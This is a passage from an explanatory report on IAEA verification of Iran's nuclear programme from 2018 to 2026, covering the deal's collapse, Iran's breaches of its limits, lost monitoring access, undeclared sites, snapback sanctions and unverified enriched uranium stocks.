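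Still, the archive did not show that Iran had exceeded any of the deal's limits since 2016. The IAEA repeated that it had no evidence of work on a nuclear explosive after 2009, according to Human Wrongs Watch's *Subject to the World's Most Robust Nuclear Verification Regime* (2018). The deal included no specific inspection method for its ban on weapons design, so the IAEA relied on the Additional Protocol to check it, as Amano explained in his Harvard speech.

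The IAEA could also give less assurance about hidden activity than its headline statement suggested. Its report of May 2018, like those of November 2016 and February 2017, described its evaluation of whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material as still "ongoing". This is normal in the early years of a protocol, and such evaluations can take a long time. The evidence for Amano's statement that Iran was keeping its commitments was strong on enrichment and stockpiles but much weaker on the ban on weapons design.

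Both readings are therefore partly right, but they concern different parts of the deal. The states chose what to limit and for how long, and the IAEA checked compliance with those limits. The critics' strongest points are about the states' choices. Where they criticize the IAEA's checks, as with military sites, the United States could have given the agency a lead and pressed it to request a visit, but it left the deal before doing so.

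### Why the IAEA had no say

The IAEA could not have prevented the withdrawal, because it was not a party to the deal and had no vote in the Joint Commission. Amano said that the deal's parties "interpret its provisions and pass judgement on compliance", and that it was not the agency's role to comment on their positions. His regular statements that Iran was implementing its commitments came close to a judgement on compliance, but they were not binding.

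The United States did not need a finding against Iran to leave the deal. In 2018 it reimposed its own sanctions, which a president could do under US law whatever the inspectors had found. It did not use the UN procedure for "significant non-performance".

If the IAEA had advised governments on whether to stay in the deal, it might have had more influence in May 2018. But Iran had admitted the inspectors partly because they did not take sides. If the agency had campaigned for the deal, its reports that Iran was complying would also have been easier for Washington to dismiss.

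Amano went somewhat beyond technical reporting. In March 2018 he told the Board, according to the IAEA, that the deal's failure would be "a great loss for nuclear verification and for multilateralism", but the warning had no visible effect on the White House.

### A year of compliance under sanctions

The inspections continued after the withdrawal because neither the Security Council's request nor the Board's authorisation depended on American participation. The remaining participants invited Amano to part of a Joint Commission meeting on 25 May 2018, where he briefed them on the IAEA's work, as he recounted in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*.

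The United States restored its sanctions in two stages, in August and November 2018. The second stage covered oil and banking and exposed foreign companies that traded with Iran to penalties. Most large European firms left. Britain, France and Germany used the IAEA's findings to argue for keeping the deal, and in January 2019 they set up a company, INSTEX, to handle trade with Iran without dollars. It had completed no transactions by May. Clean inspection reports could help persuade European governments to keep the deal, but banks that dealt with Iran still risked losing access to the American market.

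Iran kept to the limits for a year anyway. It presumably hoped that the Europeans would find a way to compensate it, and it had an interest in keeping Washington isolated. Its stockpile rose slowly, to 163.8 kg in February 2019.

On 8 May 2019, exactly a year after Trump's announcement, Iran's Supreme National Security Council ordered a halt to "some of Iran's measures under the JCPOA from today", as quoted by the IAEA (2021). Iran invoked its right under the deal to stop meeting its commitments if others did not meet theirs, and said it would no longer consider itself bound by the limits on enriched uranium and heavy water. Later that month inspectors measured 174.1 kg of enriched uranium, still 28.7 kg below the limit. On 10 June Amano told the Board that he was worried about the rising tension and called on Iran to implement its commitments in full, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA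 focus on verification and development*.

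## 2019–2025: Iran passes the limits and reduces monitoring step by step

On 8 May 2019 Rouhani gave the remaining participants 60 days to deliver the sanctions relief that Iran expected from the deal. If they failed, Iran would also enrich uranium above 3.67%, according to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*. They did not deliver it, and over the next six years Iran exceeded the deal's main limits and withdrew most of the extra monitoring. Iran exceeded the limits first, and inspectors kept the access the deal gave them until February 2021, so they could observe the early breaches.

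### How Iran passed the limits

Iran's first breach of the deal put it just 2.2 kg over the limit on enriched uranium. The IAEA counted 205.0 kg on 1 July 2019, of which 184.1 kg was hexafluoride gas. The rest was oxide, fuel and scrap, so Iran was over the limit only because the deal counted those forms too. Iran could have disputed the scrap count, but it announced the breach itself.

A week later Iran raised the enrichment level. On 7 July it sent the IAEA new design information for Natanz that gave a product of up to 5%, and on 8 July it told the agency that the actual level was about 4.5%. That same day, the IAEA reported, its online monitors showed gas above 3.67%, and inspectors took samples for the laboratory. The later steps followed the same pattern:

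| Date | What Iran did | Iran's notice | IAEA confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Exceeded the 300 kg stockpile limit | Same day | Same day |
| 8 July 2019 | Enriched above 3.67% at Natanz | 7 July | 8 July |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow | 5 November | By 11 November |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% at Fordow | 31 December 2020 | 4 January |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% at the Natanz pilot plant | 13 April | 17 April |

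In January 2020 Iran also said that it would no longer observe any limit on its centrifuges.

Iran had little reason to hide these steps, because it wanted to put pressure on the Europeans and a secret breach would not have done so. The quick confirmations are therefore weak evidence of how well the IAEA would have detected a hidden breach. They do show that the agency could check an announced change within days, so governments did not have to argue about the facts.

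The steps of 2019 were easy to reverse, and The Iran Primer judged that August that they had not significantly changed breakout time. Enriching to 60% did shorten it significantly. A plant could make 90% enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 from about 49 kg of uranium at 60%. If the waste were 20% uranium-235, this would take only about 60 separative work units, compared with 5,400 starting from natural uranium. Outside analysts estimate that one of Iran's advanced IR-6 centrifuges delivers roughly five units a year. At that rate, a single cascade of 174 machines could do the work in about four weeks.

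The IAEA estimated that by 17 May 2025 Iran held 9,247.6 kg of enriched uranium, more than 45 times the deal's limit. Of this, 408.6 kg was enriched to 60%, enough for about eight weapons on the assumptions above. In December 2024 Iran had begun to feed two cascades at Fordow with uranium gas enriched to 20% instead of 5%, which raised their output of 60% uranium to over 34 kg a month, or one significant quantity about every five weeks.

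Iran replied that IAEA rules set no limit on enrichment levels and that the agency was monitoring Iran's uranium enriched to 60% (Permanent Mission of Iran to the IAEA, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). Both points were true at the time. The IAEA was concerned that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons producing such material.

### Paragraphs 26 and 36

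Iran argued that the deal itself allowed it to reduce its compliance. Paragraph 26 records Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Paragraph 36 allows Iran to do this if it believes other participants are not meeting their commitments and the Joint Commission fails to resolve the matter. Rouhani cited paragraph 26 in May 2019. In January 2020 Javad Zarif, then foreign minister, wrote that Iran had "exhausted" the dispute procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service.

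Britain, France and Germany rejected this. On 14 January 2020 they referred Iran's breaches to the same dispute procedure, and that November they repeated that they did "not accept the argument that Iran is entitled to reduce compliance". They also denied that Iran had ever triggered the procedure. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that any government took action under the European referral. The US government was closer to Iran's view, saying that under the deal's terms Iran could stop performing its commitments once Washington had reimposed sanctions.

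The deal's text gave Iran a reasonable case, at least for exceeding the limits. The Europeans had not restored their own sanctions, but paragraph 26 makes no exception for participants who opposed the sanctions that came back. A lawyer could still argue that the paragraph only gives notice of Iran's intentions, since it records what Iran "has stated" and not what the others accepted. Paragraph 36 grants a clearer right, but only after a procedure, and the two sides disagreed about whether Iran had completed it.

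Iran had a much weaker case for suspending modified Code 3.1, the rule on early notice of new facilities, as it did again in February 2021. Iran called the rule one of the deal's voluntary measures. The IAEA repeated its 2007 answer that Iran could not drop the rule on its own, and added that the deal had no effect on Iran's obligations under its safeguards agreement. In June 2023 Iran's atomic energy organisation indicated that it had chosen sites for new reactors, but Iran did not send the preliminary designs the IAEA asked for.

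### February 2021: the IAEA records but cannot look

In November 2020 Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano as Director General, reported no change in Iran's cooperation with monitoring under the deal. That month assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the Amad project. In early December Iran's parliament passed a law called the Strategic Action Plan to Remove Sanctions. It required the government to start enriching uranium to 20% and, if the other participants did not ease oil and banking sanctions within two months, to end inspections beyond those its safeguards agreement required.

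On 15 February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's other transparency measures on 23 February. The agency's access then shrank in stages:

| Date | What happened | What the IAEA lost |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2021 | Iran stopped the deal's extra measures and the Additional Protocol | Visits to undeclared places, daily access to Natanz and Fordow on request, and current data on centrifuge parts, ore concentrate and heavy water |
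| 23 June 2021 | An attack damaged cameras at the Karaj workshop | Part of the recorded data on centrifuge parts |
| June to December 2021 | Karaj had no working IAEA cameras | Any record of what the workshop made |
| June 2022 | Iran had 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor and a flow meter removed | All recording that went beyond the safeguards agreement |
| September 2023 | Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors | About a third of the most experienced core group |

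Grossi negotiated a temporary understanding in Tehran two days before the February deadline. For up to three months, the cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and the flow meter at the heavy-water plant would keep running, but their data would stay in Iran under seal. Inspectors could service the equipment and replace the storage media, but they could not see the data until Iran returned to the deal. Grossi called this "not a replacement for what we used to have". Iran and the IAEA extended the understanding to 24 June, and Iran also allowed servicing after that.

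The arrangement gave up early warning but kept recordings that the IAEA could check later. If Iran had made thousands of rotors in March 2021, nobody outside Iran would have known that spring, but the IAEA could have counted them later if the deal was revived. This would work only if the recordings were complete and Iran released them. The recordings had gaps within four months, and there is no public sign that Iran ever released them.

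### The gap at Karaj

The workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, made centrifuge parts. After it was attacked in June 2021, in what Iran called terrorism, Iran removed the four IAEA cameras there. On 12 September, Grossi and Iran agreed that inspectors could service the agency's equipment, and later that month they did so everywhere except Karaj. Iran's ambassador in Vienna said both sides had understood that the agreement excluded Karaj, because security and judicial investigations were still under way there. Grossi reported that it excluded no location.

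The IAEA installed new cameras in December. It later said it could not be certain that Iran had made nothing there in the meantime, and that it could no longer recover a full record of rotor and bellows production since February 2021. It could still check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the surviving footage, but that is a weaker test. If the cameras had recorded 5,000 rotors and Iran declared 5,500, saying it had made the other 500 during the gap, the footage could not contradict that figure or reveal another 1,000 that Iran left out.

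### June 2022: the cameras come down

On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's Board passed a resolution criticising Iran over the undeclared locations described below. Iran told the agency in a letter the same day that it would remove the monitoring equipment that went beyond the safeguards agreement. Inspectors began removing it the next day at a research centre in Tehran and two workshops in Esfahan, and stored the cameras and their data on site under IAEA seals. Grossi said that "forty-something" other cameras stayed (Los Angeles Times, *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says*, 2022).

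Grossi said that if the IAEA could reinstall its equipment within three to four weeks, it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the data it had collected so far. A longer gap would call for much stricter checks, because a workshop could produce more centrifuges unseen. At a hypothetical 300 rotors a month, a three-week gap could hide enough rotors for about 200 centrifuges, and a three-year gap enough for more than 10,000.

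The break became permanent. By September 2022 Grossi was warning that even if Iran returned to the deal, the agency would have to establish how complete and accurate the recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 were. He said "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming Iran's declared centrifuges and heavy water, as quoted by The Jewish Press (2022).

### Why the IAEA could not restore the count

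In May 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and would not be able to restore it.

To work out how many centrifuges Iran might have outside its declared plants, the IAEA has to take the machines and rotors that existed in February 2021, add those made since, and subtract those that failed and those now installed at declared sites. It knew the first number fairly well, and inspectors could still count the installed machines. In May 2025 the two main plants at Natanz and Fordow had 117 installed cascades of up to 174 centrifuges each, or about 20,000 machines.

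The other two numbers depended on Iran's word. No independent observer had monitored the workshops since June 2022, and Iran could attribute any shortfall to breakage, because the IAEA had also lost the right to check whether a replaced machine had failed. New measurements could not make up for the missing monitoring. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium if they find it, but an unused rotor leaves nothing to measure once it has left the workshop. Purchase records for carbon fibre or interviews with workers might narrow the range, but Iran would have to supply most of that evidence too.

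Iran's breaches of the limits and its cuts to monitoring made each other worse. In 2015 a secret plant would have needed thousands of centrifuges. By 2025 a single cascade of 174 could have turned 60% uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about a month. That was less than 1% of the centrifuges Iran had installed, and without a reliable figure for how many it had produced, inspectors could easily have missed an error that small.

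Diplomats therefore expected any new deal to begin with a "baseline", a new, full inventory of Iran's programme. According to The Star's *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025), they recognised that some of the gaps had lasted too long to be filled completely.

### What the safeguards agreement still gave

Iran would still have had to take the 60% uranium from its declared plants, which IAEA inspectors continued to visit under the safeguards agreement. To show how extensive these inspections were, Iran cited the agency's figures for 2024. Iran accounted for 493 of the 682 inspections and 1,260 of the 1,895 inspector-days in the 32 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force.

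The IAEA said it had verified all the 60% uranium produced at Fordow and the Natanz pilot plant. Its figures for low enriched uranium were less exact, because it could no longer measure the gas inside the machines as part of the total stock and could verify Natanz's output only after Iran removed it from the process. A small part of the total therefore rested on Iran's estimates.

The agreement also allowed swab sampling, which detected uranium enriched to near weapons grade in 2023. On 21 January, inspectors at Fordow found that Iran was running two IR-6 cascades in a way that was "substantially different" from what it had declared, according to Ynet's *Uranium particles enriched to near weapons-grade found in Iran, UN report confirms*. They took samples the next day. The samples contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, according to an Agence France-Presse story on the IAEA's confidential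 report (Metzler, 2023).

A particle proves that gas enriched to that level was present in the plant, but not how much of it there was. Iran said that unintended fluctuations might have occurred during startup or a change of feed cylinder. This is plausible, since enrichment levels inside a cascade can overshoot while the flow settles. By November 2023 the IAEA had resolved its questions about the particles. Separately, Iran should have reported its change to the cascades beforehand so that the agency could adapt its checks, and the IAEA called its failure to do so "inconsistent" with Iran's obligations (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Chief Sounds Alarm on Iran Nuclear Progress*).

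Even without the deal's extra rights, inspectors found something Iran had not announced. The monitor that Iran removed in 2022 would not have helped, because it was in the main plant at Natanz. But the laboratory results took about a month to reach governments, roughly the time one cascade would have needed to produce a weapon's worth of uranium from the 60% stock. The IAEA decided to inspect Fordow more often.

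### The joint statement and the experienced inspectors

The discovery gave Grossi a reason to return to Tehran. On 4 March 2023 he and Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, issued a joint statement there. Iran said it was ready to provide more information about the undeclared locations and would voluntarily allow "further appropriate verification and monitoring activities", with the details to follow. The IAEA then installed enrichment monitors at Fordow and the Natanz pilot plant, and cameras in workshops that made centrifuge parts. Grossi told the Board that progress had "come to a standstill" by November. The cameras did not restore the IAEA's count of the centrifuges Iran had made, and in May 2025 the agency still gave February 2021 as the last time it had verified centrifuge manufacturing.

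On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Grossi said in an IAEA statement (2023) that they were among the agency's most experienced experts, with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". Iran called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023).

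The IAEA conceded that the safeguards agreement lets a state refuse individual inspectors, but Grossi told the Board that Iran's use of the right was "unprecedented" (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*). Iran replied that about 125 inspectors remained and that the complaint concerned a handful from three European states. The total was right, but a headcount doesn't measure the skills of the inspectors Iran excluded. The Fordow case had begun when someone on a visit recognised that a cascade was running differently from its declared design. Nobody has said publicly whether any of the excluded inspectors took part in that visit.

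An attempt to repair the damage failed in late 2024. In mid-November, during Grossi's visit, Iran said it would consider accepting four more experienced inspectors, and the two sides discussed halting the growth of Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%. On 16 November inspectors verified that Iran had begun preparing for the halt. On 21 November the Board criticised Iran's lack of cooperation and asked Grossi for a full assessment of undeclared nuclear material, in a resolution sponsored by Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Iran returned to its earlier production rate, increased it sharply in December, and then refused the four inspectors.

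Iran blamed the governments that had pushed the resolution through. It had responded to earlier resolutions in similar ways. It had the cameras removed after the resolution of June 2022, and it began making 60% uranium at Fordow within days of another on 17 November 2022. The governments behind the resolutions had no staff at Natanz for Iran to expel, but the IAEA did, so Iran could respond to a Board vote by reducing the access of inspectors who had no part in it. But the Board could hardly have stayed silent about undeclared uranium to protect that access, since the access was partly meant for finding such material.

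### Four undeclared locations

The investigation behind those resolutions began in 2019, while Iran was still applying the Additional Protocol. The IAEA took samples at Turquzabad in Tehran in February 2019. In August 2020, after the seven-month dispute over access, it took samples at Varamin and at a location it called Marivan. It found processed uranium at all three sites. It did not return to the razed site at Lavisan-Shian.

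| Location | The IAEA's assessment | Iran's explanation | Status in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Storage of nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment | A site of warehouses and scrap; sabotage | Open |
| Varamin | A pilot plant for processing ore and converting uranium, 1999–2003 | Extraction of sodium sulphate; sabotage | Open |
| Marivan | Explosive tests in preparation for the use of neutron detectors | A former mine; disposal of old munitions | "No longer outstanding" |
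| Lavisan-Shian | Drilling and chemical processing of uranium metal | A matter closed in 2004; land cleared for a road | "No longer outstanding" |

The last column is easy to misread because the IAEA kept its assessment that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear work in the Lavisan-Shian and Marivan cases, even after it stopped pursuing them. It stopped pursuing Lavisan-Shian because Iran had cleared the site and provided too little information, and it closed Marivan after Iran offered a possible explanation for the particles.

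The most practical question was where the material at Turquzabad had gone. Satellite images showed people scraping the ground there from November 2018. The swabs then picked up particles of natural, low enriched and slightly depleted uranium. The IAEA traced some of the containers stored there to Varamin, but the work at Varamin did not explain all the types of particle. The agency concluded that some containers had left Turquzabad intact in 2018 for an unknown place. Iran said it had dismantled all of them on the spot and promised information on the remains, but had not supplied it by February 2025.

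Ordinary accounting also reopened a question about a Tehran laboratory, where the IAEA had accepted in 2015 that a gap in the records was within the measurement uncertainty. In March 2022 Iran dissolved uranium waste and metal from the laboratory, and inspectors measured less uranium than Iran had declared. After Iran corrected its accounts, the IAEA concluded that some uranium from metal-making experiments in 1995–2000 was missing and that measurement error could not explain it. Iran rejected the calculation. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, write that the experiments produced about 10 kg of undeclared metal, and that the IAEA believed Iran had used some of it at Lavisan-Shian to make neutron sources for starting the chain reaction in a bomb. The agency could not tell whether the rest had been used up,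 mixed with declared material or hidden.

On 31 May 2025, the IAEA delivered the assessment that the Board had requested. It concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. It also said that the agency had no credible indications of a current programme of this kind. Albright and colleagues thought the assessment was too narrow because it did not connect the four locations to the roughly 15 other main sites described in Iran's nuclear archive.

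Iran replied on 3 June that the Board had closed the subject in December 2015, that the case relied on material fabricated by Israel, and that its security services had found new clues that saboteurs had contaminated Turquzabad and Varamin. The Board's 2015 decision had not taken away the IAEA's right to ask questions. Iran's complaint about sources has some merit for Lavisan-Shian, where the inspectors had no useful samples and had to rely on documents and other information. It is much weaker for the sites where the IAEA's own swabs found uranium. The sabotage theory would require somebody to have planted several different kinds of uranium, and it doesn't explain why Iran scraped the ground at Turquzabad before the inspectors arrived.

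Iran ended its answer by warning that if the other governments persisted, it would be compelled to take "appropriate decisions". The Board was due to meet on 9 June.

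## 2025–2026: strikes, restored sanctions and the loss of access

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, for the first time since 2005. Britain, France, Germany and the United States had drafted the resolution. Nineteen members voted for it, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined. By the end of June every IAEA inspector had left.

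The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain the uranium at undeclared locations, not the uranium enriched to 60%, which Iran had declared and inspectors were still verifying. The Board separately found in the resolution that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the Board can report a case to the Security Council on that ground alone. As in 2005, it left that decision for a later vote.

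Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for Fordow, according to DW. Iran declared a plant at Esfahan to the IAEA, which calls it the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, and agreed to let inspectors visit, but the bombing began before they could.

### The strikes and the suspension

Over 12 days Israel and the United States hit Fordow, both enrichment plants at Natanz, several facilities at Esfahan and the heavy-water reactor near Arak. Grossi withdrew his inspectors for their safety. In late June Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law, citing safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi had said on 13 June that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but he had not condemned either government by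 name.

The IAEA and Iran spent the summer negotiating the inspectors' return. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo. Grossi later described it as a practical way to address Iran's security concerns while allowing the necessary checks, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. By the time of the signing, the Europeans had started a 30-day countdown to the return of UN sanctions.

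### How snapback works

The negotiators of 2015 had wanted a way to restore the old UN sanctions that Russia and China could not block. The UN Security Council wrote it into paragraphs 11 to 13 of Resolution 2231:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. Within 30 days the Council must vote on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted one after 10 days, the Council's president must do so.
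3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the sanctions resolutions of 2006 to 2010 apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. This normally protects a state that is friendly with a permanent member, since Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions on Iran. Under paragraph 11, however, members vote on keeping the sanctions lifted, so the sanctions return if a permanent member vetoes the resolution or it gets too few votes. The United States, Britain or France could each have restored them alone by veto.

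Nobody rules on whether the state that gives notice is right. That state can stop the process within the 30 days by telling the Council that the issue has been resolved, so the parties can use that time to bargain. Restored sanctions do not apply to contracts that companies had already signed, provided the contracts were consistent with the deal.

### The failed American attempt of 2020

The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Paragraph 10 of the resolution names the United States as one of the "JCPOA participants", and nothing in the resolution provides for removing a name, so Washington argued that it could still give notice.

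Thirteen of the 15 Council members objected that the United States had left the deal and was therefore no longer a participant. The Council's president did not put a draft resolution to a vote. In September 2020 the United States announced that the sanctions had returned, but other governments did not apply them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

The American reading had some support in the text, but the clause was meant to protect participants that complied with the deal, and the United States had stopped complying. The episode also showed that snapback was less automatic than it looked, because sanctions only work if other governments accept that they are in force.

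### Snapback in 2025

Britain, France and Germany had never left the deal, so the objection raised in 2020 did not apply to them. They gave notice on 28 August 2025, saying that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019. They could not have waited much longer, because the resolution was due to expire on 18 October and the notice period would have run past that date if they had started it after mid-September.

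The three governments offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran signed the Cairo agreement 12 days after the notice, presumably in part to satisfy them, but they decided it was not enough. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained. The draft was five votes short of passing, so the Western powers did not need their vetoes. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the decision by six months failed by the same margin, and the old sanctions resolutions took effect again on 28 September.

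Russia and China said the notice was invalid because the Europeans had not completed the deal's dispute procedure and had failed to deliver the sanctions relief Iran expected. The resolution's text favours the Europeans. In paragraph 10 the Council only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures, and paragraph 11 does not require the state that gives notice to have kept all its promises. The complaint is stronger on grounds of fairness, since Iran had lost much of the promised trade before it exceeded any of the limits on uranium.

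On 18 October Iran declared that the deal was over and that its restrictions no longer applied. Russia and China agreed that Resolution 2231 had expired that day, ending all UN measures against Iran. Their position rests on paragraph 8, which ends the resolution after ten years, but under paragraph 9 the resolution does not expire if snapback has already taken place. Both sides therefore agree that the deal's limits no longer apply, but disagree about whether the stricter demands that preceded them are back in force.

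### What remained of the IAEA's mandate

The IAEA had been checking two sets of obligations in Iran, and only the one that came from the deal ended.

| Task | Legal basis | Status since autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the deal's limits and operate its extra monitoring | Resolution 2231, paragraph 3 | Ended in practice |
| Verify that Iran has suspended enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water projects | Security Council resolutions of 2006–2010 | Restored according to the Board; void according to Iran, Russia and China |
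| Account for declared nuclear material and ask about undeclared material | Safeguards agreement of 1974 | In force, but Iran blocks most of the work |
| Visit undeclared places at short notice | Additional Protocol | Not in force; the Board "calls upon" Iran to apply it |

The first row needs a qualification, because paragraph 12 lists the parts of Resolution 2231 that end with snapback and the request to the IAEA is not among them. But the request covered Iran's commitments only while they lasted. Iran had removed the extra monitoring equipment by 2022 and renounced the commitments in October 2025, which left the IAEA nothing to verify under the request.

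The Board settled the second dispute by accepting the Western reading. In a resolution of 20 November 2025, published by the IAEA, it asked Grossi to report every quarter on the safeguards agreement and the restored resolutions, in parallel to the Security Council. It also asked for the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium.

Inspectors had been making some progress until then. Grossi told the Board on 19 November that they had returned to many undamaged facilities, but not to the bombed ones. The resolution prompted Iran to formally cancel the Cairo agreement, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). Iran had already warned that the return of UN sanctions would end the agreement, so it may have failed before the vote.

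### The war of 2026 and the referral

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and again hit nuclear facilities. The intense fighting wound down in April, but the two sides did not formally end the war. By autumn the IAEA was still working at only one facility in Iran, the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. It visited the plant twice in the three months before its November 2026 report, compared with about 120 inspections a quarter across Iran in 2024.

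The Board responded with two more resolutions. On 10 June 2026 it regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance and stressed that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 9 September it reported Iran to the Security Council, 15 months after finding it in non-compliance. The votes in favour rose from 19 for the June 2025 resolution to 21 and then 23, and Russia and China opposed all three.

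In 2006, when the Security Council's permanent members agreed, a referral led to binding demands and sanctions. The 2026 referral could achieve much less, because snapback had already restored everything the Council had demanded of Iran by 2010, and Russia or China could veto anything further. Both countries joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Ali Vaez of Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

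When the Council met on 27 October, Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda, as Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reported. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the agenda passed 11 to 2 and Grossi gave his briefing. On 17 September the two governments had already ended the Council's mandate for independent monitoring of whether states were complying with the sanctions, according to Nichols's *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026). They could do this because snapback, which could restore sanctions over their objections, did not require the Council to continue the monitoring.

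### The uranium nobody has verified

In the report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's high enriched uranium more than a year earlier. The Business Times reported in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* that the agency could not verify the state or location of 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, or of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels.

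The 440.9 kg is the IAEA's estimate for 13 June 2025, the day of the first strikes. It fits the agency's May figure plus about a month's production.

The stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. Dividing that by the significant quantity of 25 kg gives 10.6, which is why the stock is commonly said to be enough for ten weapons. The real number depends on how much uranium-235 Iran would leave in the waste when it enriched the stock to 90%. If the waste were 20% uranium-235, as assumed earlier, there would be enough for nine weapons. If Iran did more enrichment work and brought the waste down to 5%, each weapon would take about 43 kg of the stock, and there would be enough for ten. In either case, Iran would still have to build the weapons.

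The lower-enriched uranium weighs 20 times as much but matters less in the short run, because it takes much longer to enrich to weapons grade. A single IR-6 cascade could produce a weapon's worth from 60% uranium in about four weeks, but would need about 21 months starting from 3.67%.

Some of the 60% uranium may still be where inspectors last knew it to be. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That would be nearly five significant quantities. Up to 240 kg more would be elsewhere or destroyed. The entire stock would weigh about 650 kg as hexafluoride gas, so Iran could have moved it by road in a few vehicles.

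The bombing also damaged the accounting of Iran's enriched uranium, and the inspectors' return would not repair it. Suppose Iran presented 380 kg and said that the explosions had scattered the rest. Inspectors would have to judge whether contamination in the collapsed buildings could account for the other 61 kg, which is more than one weapon's worth. They could no longer settle the question by weighing cylinders, as they could before the strikes, and Iran could blame almost any shortfall on the attackers.

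Inspectors cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has made, and they also do not know what is inside the enrichment plant it declared at Isfahan. Since the strikes, Iran has rejected repeated requests to visit the plant. The IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran. If Iran had followed modified Code 3.1, inspectors could have watched the plant's construction.

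### "Cannot verify" and "has diverted"

The IAEA wrote in its November report that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". That would be true whether the uranium is under rubble, scattered, in ordinary storage that Iran has not disclosed, or in a secret enrichment plant. News reports and politicians easily turn the statement into a claim that Iran has taken the uranium for weapons, which the agency has not said.

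The phrase has also changed its meaning since June 2025, although the wording is nearly the same. Before the strikes, the agency could account for the declared stock but could not rule out that undeclared material from the former weapons programme was still hidden. Since the strikes, the doubt has extended to the declared stock, including the uranium enriched to 60%.

The evidence against the worst case is limited. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that remote monitoring had found no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities. But Iran would not need to rebuild them if it had a small plant elsewhere, and satellites cannot detect centrifuges inside a mountain. Grossi added that nothing replaces access. The agency had also reported renewed activity near the bombed sites in February, which could have been anything from clearing debris to recovering uranium.

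Iran says the attacks caused the gap, and they did start it. Inspectors had been in its facilities almost daily until the bombing. But according to Grossi, they had been ready to return "for many months", and Iran has also refused access to declared facilities that nobody attacked. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, calls safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". That may be true of a collapsed tunnel, but it does not explain why Iran has not sent the IAEA a written account of its uranium, which would require no visit.

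### Did inspections help the attackers?

Iran's more convincing explanation is that an attacker could learn from such an account where to strike. It has accused the United States and Israel of using IAEA findings as a pretext for attacks, and has separately said that they could use the inspectors' information to choose targets.

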